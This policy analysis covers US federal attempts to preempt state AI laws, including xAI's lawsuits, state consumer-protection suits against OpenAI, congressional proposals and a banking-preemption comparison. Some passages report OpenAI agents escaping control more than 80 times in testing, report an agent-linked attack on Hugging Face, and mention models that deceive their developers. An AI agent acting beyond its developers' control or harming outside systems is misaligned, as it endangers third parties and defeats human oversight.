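Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April 2026 and argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected in part to an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argued that this exemption authorised deliberate unequal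 treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the political case that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department did not mention the act's possible effects on interstate commerce in its complaint, or the task force in its press statement. Interstate commerce was the first legal ground on Trump's list, but the department did not use it in the one case it joined against the law he had named. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being.

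In May, before any court had ruled on the act, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law. The replacement dropped:

- the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination;
- the requirement that businesses run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact.

It kept:

- notice to people when AI plays a part in an important decision;
- an explanation when the decision goes against them;
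- a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

Colorado had been moving towards a weaker law long before the federal lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed the act in 2024 and asked legislators to revise it. Businesses lobbied for changes, and the legislature postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump's order. Even Attorney General Weiser, who would have enforced the act, had told Congress that it imposed unnecessary costs. The lawsuit and the approaching start date probably made legislators more willing to settle in May, but they probably would not have kept the original act intact without the suit.

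Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the law at the centre of the FTC's July proposal had already been repealed. But the FTC's statement refers to the "recently revised" act, so the agency apparently saw a problem with the new version too. That objection is hard to understand, because a company can give notice and offer human review without changing what its model produces.

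### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law concerns a narrower and less disputed harm. It forbids websites and software developers to let users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one House member supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

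xAI, whose Grok chatbot can generate images, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the ban was too broad and restricted speech because of its content, in violation of the First Amendment. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Minnesota had said that it passed the ban partly because tools like xAI's were generating child sexual abuse material, so the case shows how little the order's child-safety exemption restrains the department in court.

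The U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota (2026), refused emergency relief on 31 July because xAI had waited to request it until nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. Frank again cited the delay, found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and concluded that the public interest strongly favoured the state. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's case record, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

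xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the ban on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Appeals courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so the judges may have seen merit in the speech claim. It is also unclear how far the order reaches. News reports describe the whole ban as blocked, but in the lower court xAI had asked only for protection from enforcement against itself.

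xAI did worse in California, where it challenged a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March a federal judge declined to block that law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (1) (2026).

### Could these tools create a vacuum?

None of these attempts could block nearly all AI-specific state laws at once, as the moratorium would have. A lawsuit targets one law at a time, and the state can defend it, appeal, or pass a new version that avoids the problem. A win can still affect other states. For example, if the Eighth Circuit ruled that Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment, the ruling would bind federal trial courts in all seven states in the circuit.

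The legal ground for striking down a state law also affects whether Congress could fill the gap. If a court strikes down the law for burdening interstate commerce, Congress can pass a similar rule for the whole country or authorise the states to keep theirs. If the court finds that the law violates free speech, Congress usually cannot pass the same rule either. A broad free-speech victory for xAI could therefore leave a gap that is narrower than the one the attorneys general warned of but harder to close, because neither the states nor Congress could regulate the harm in that way.

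States might also back down without losing in court. A small state may not want to pay for years of litigation against the Justice Department, and legislators may drop a bill that could cost their state a grant. This effect is hard to measure because such decisions leave little trace. Colorado is the most likely example, but its law was already in trouble. Minnesota's legislators, by contrast, passed the nudification ban almost unanimously about five months after Trump signed the order.

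The funding threat has not really been tested, since Commerce has not said which states would lose money. A federal offer affecting California's internet regulations suggests how it might work. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion federal grant for building broadband. Accepting it would stop California from enforcing its own internet regulations for 14 years, four years longer than the House's moratorium would have lasted.

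## What would still police AI if state AI laws were blocked

Supporters of preemption reply to the attorneys general that generally applicable law, whose limits are disputed, would still cover AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to cases where existing rules have already covered it. Judges needed no new rule about AI to punish lawyers who filed briefs with fake AI-generated citations. When brokers began using generative AI, their industry regulator referred them to its existing rules.

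Cato's argument depends partly on the assumption that the moratorium would block only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI, a limit the House text did not contain. Cato also accepts that states would have less room to regulate AI models themselves. It worries that general laws may restrict AI too much, so it suggests letting regulators waive some of them for trial periods. If Congress took all of this advice, it would weaken the general laws it was relying on to police AI.

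### The suits against OpenAI

In 2026 eleven states tested how far existing law reaches by suing OpenAI, most of them over its chatbot, ChatGPT.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main legal grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | Consumer protection; also privacy law in Montana |
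| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive practices, children's online safety |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

None of these grounds comes from a law written for AI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, all under Florida law. Four use the state's statute on unfair and deceptive trade practices, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In one of the four, Florida accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A federal privacy law forbids that, but Florida treats the breach as an unfair practice under its own statute and expressly says it is not bringing any federal claim.

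The deception claims are the most familiar. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but Florida says the chatbot gave users advice on suicide and violence. The product-liability claims are harder to prove, because Florida must persuade a court that a chatbot is a product and that OpenAI could reasonably have designed it more safely. *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, published by The Decoder, calls this approach unusual, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, to go ahead.

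The eight October suits came from separate states but share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes. Texas combined its deceptive-practices claim with one under a state law on children's use of online services, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). States can copy one another's suits fairly easily because most have similar consumer-protection statutes, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted about an earlier case.

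California's suit is about AI agents, not chatbot conversations. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Iowa's suit also has a separate count on agent testing. California's nuisance claim can address a danger to the public even if the company has not misled a customer. The state's unfair-competition statute also lets it sue over breaches of other laws. If California used that statute to enforce SB 53, its law on advanced models, a moratorium would probably block that part of the case.

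Some states want remedies that look a lot like AI regulation. Florida asked a judge on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). A court that agreed would impose something close to a licence under an ordinary consumer-protection statute.

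This supports Cato's claim that general law is powerful, but it also complicates the case for preemption. A judge in one Florida county could affect which models OpenAI develops for the whole country, which is the kind of spillover that supporters of preemption complain about. Under the 2025 moratorium, OpenAI could also have argued that such an order was blocked because it regulated AI models, even though the underlying statute survived.

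### What general law does not supply

The suits show that state officials can bring serious cases without AI-specific law. They are much weaker evidence of whether the officials will win or could have prevented the harm. A consumer-protection case usually begins after someone has complained, and a contested one can take years.

Deception law also depends heavily on what a company has said. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. A developer that never described its testing would be harder to sue for deception, although the state could still argue that releasing an untested product was unfair or negligent. A law that requires developers to publish their safety plans removes this advantage of staying silent and gives the state a written commitment to enforce.

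General consumer law also does not require a company to report that it has lost control of a model, so states have to ask. After the Hugging Face attack, Iowa's attorney general led fifteen states in asking OpenAI to explain itself, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California used subpoenas, which are compulsory, but says OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the California Attorney General complains that the company would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

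AI-specific law had not solved this problem either. California's SB 53 was already in force and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But its definition covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It separately covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 incidents may have fallen outside this definition. California would lose this reporting duty under a moratorium, though the duty already seems narrower than the state needs.

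Discrimination law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. But a rejected applicant may not know that a program was involved, and one rejection reveals little about how the program treats other applicants. Colorado's revised law addresses the first problem by requiring notice and an explanation. Without such a law, applicants may have no reason to suspect that they have a good legal claim.

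### What federal agencies do

The FTC has continued to sue companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when it was only 53% accurate in tests on general writing. In August it sued Air AI over claims about how much money its customers could make. Both cases apply the ordinary ban on deception, much as the state suits do. In September the FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children, but an inquiry does not impose design requirements on chatbot companies.

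The FTC has also pulled back on policing AI. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, saying the settlement burdened innovation. By July 2026 it was arguing that federal law overrides some state rules on AI outputs. The statute the FTC enforces is as broad as before, but how much it protects people depends on which cases the commissioners bring. If Congress blocked state AI laws, states would be less able to make up for cases the FTC didn't bring.

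Consumer finance has the same problem. To show that existing law covers AI, Cato quotes Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2023 that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one from 2022 that told lenders they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use a complicated algorithm. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires those reasons, so Chopra's statement remains true. But lenders now have less guidance on what the law requires and less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

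A month earlier, President Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group without proof that anyone intended it. Algorithmic discrimination often takes this form. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring such cases where the law allows, but they would have less federal help.

Congress has filled one gap with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers much of what state deepfake laws cover, but Minnesota's ban goes further because it applies to the software that makes the images, even if nobody publishes them.

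Federal oversight of the most advanced models is mainly voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a framework that lets developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the government has used other powers to put more pressure on developers, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

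So frontier AI has some federal oversight, but it gives the public few rights. The Information reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the tests. Access shortly before release also does little about accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

### What Congress might put in place of state law

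The proposals of 2026 differ from the moratorium because most of them would create federal rules. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it would put in place | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Rules on AI development, and other AI laws that impose undue burdens | Some new protections, notably for children; no new AI regulator | Recommendations to Congress |
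| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety frameworks and fines for large developers | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Weaker rules only | A regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | No stronger state laws | Approval before release of advanced models | Not enacted |
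| SAFE AI Act | No stronger state laws | Evaluators inside companies; liability for some harms by models | Discussion draft |

The White House framework comes closest to what the attorneys general warned about. It would keep generally applicable laws and some state powers, such as protecting children. But it would have Congress displace state rules on AI development and would rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead. Those agencies have no general duty to check advanced models, so the framework would put very little in place of state laws such as SB 53.

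In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a better exchange. Their draft would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The duty would also cover models used only internally, which would help with accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

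Trahan's office said that state attorneys general would be able to enforce the new standards, which was one of their main requests in 2025. The office also described California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier-safety laws as "federalized", though the draft does not distinguish this from preempting them. California's law on training-data summaries would also be preempted, and it is less clear what would replace it.

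The strongest complaint about the draft was that it would set a ceiling, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued would stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a good test, but he applied it partly to state laws on child safety and consumer protection, many of which the draft would leave alone because they deal with how companies deploy AI. The draft's own duties overlap substantially with those in the frontier laws it would displace, so any gap would probably be narrow at first. It could grow during the three years if models changed quickly and Congress did not update the rules.

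Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), moved to floor preemption in its November revision, which lets states keep stricter rules. This removes most of the risk of a vacuum, even though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, as Transformer pointed out in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the federal regulator did little, California could still enforce its own law. A federal ceiling would leave a gap in that case because it would block stricter state laws.

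Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would both leave stronger state laws in force. Most of SAFE AI's measures would not start for 18 months. This would only delay the new federal rules, because the draft sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. But a bill that blocked state laws immediately and postponed its own rules would create a temporary regulatory vacuum.

### What happened when banks escaped state law

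The effects of federal preemption can be measured in banking. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from state laws against predatory lending. These laws limited risky or abusive terms in expensive mortgages, such as penalties for paying off a loan early. Many other lenders still had to obey the laws, so economists could compare the two groups.

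*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compared mortgages before and after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. It used lenders outside the OCC's authority and states without such laws as comparison groups. If a general housing boom had caused all the change, it should have appeared in those groups too. The paper found that national banks made more mortgages with risky features after the exemption. Competitors still under state law also moved towards riskier loans, especially where national banks had a large share of the market.

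In an earlier paper, *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), Di Maggio and Kermani estimated that the exemption increased annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006. They associated that increase with a 3.3% rise in the annual growth rate of house prices and a 2.2% expansion of employment in businesses that serve local customers. Lending, prices and employment then fell sharply. Borrowers missed fewer payments during the boom and more during the bust, so the exemption might have looked like a success in a study that ended in 2006.

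In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, Ding, Quercia, Reid and White (2012) compared loans from lenders that were exempt from the state laws with loans from lenders that were not. They found that the exemption increased the risk of default on the exempt lenders' loans. Default is closer to the harm the state laws were meant to prevent than total lending is.

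The OCC had a serious defence, because it had safeguards of its own when it overrode state law. Its rule barred national banks from lending mainly on the value of a borrower's home without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and its examiners inspected banks. After the crash, the OCC argued that national banks had made only a small share of subprime loans, the high-risk mortgages at the centre of the crisis. That is a good reason not to blame the exemption for the whole crisis, but it doesn't rebut the studies' narrower finding that lending became riskier where the exemption took effect. In 2010 Congress made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer-finance laws.

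The banking comparison is worrying for AI in one respect. National banks had a dedicated federal regulator with long experience and the power to inspect them, and removing state law still seems to have made lending riskier. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, and the 2025 moratorium offered nothing nearly as strong in place of state law.

The effect sizes from the lending studies do not apply to AI, though. Economists could count defaults, and the lending laws restricted specific terms that banks quickly began to use again. Many state AI laws are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent, and some may prevent very little. The lending exemption also covered only some lenders, so the studies could compare them with the others. A national moratorium would apply to every AI company, so any harm it caused would be much harder to measure.
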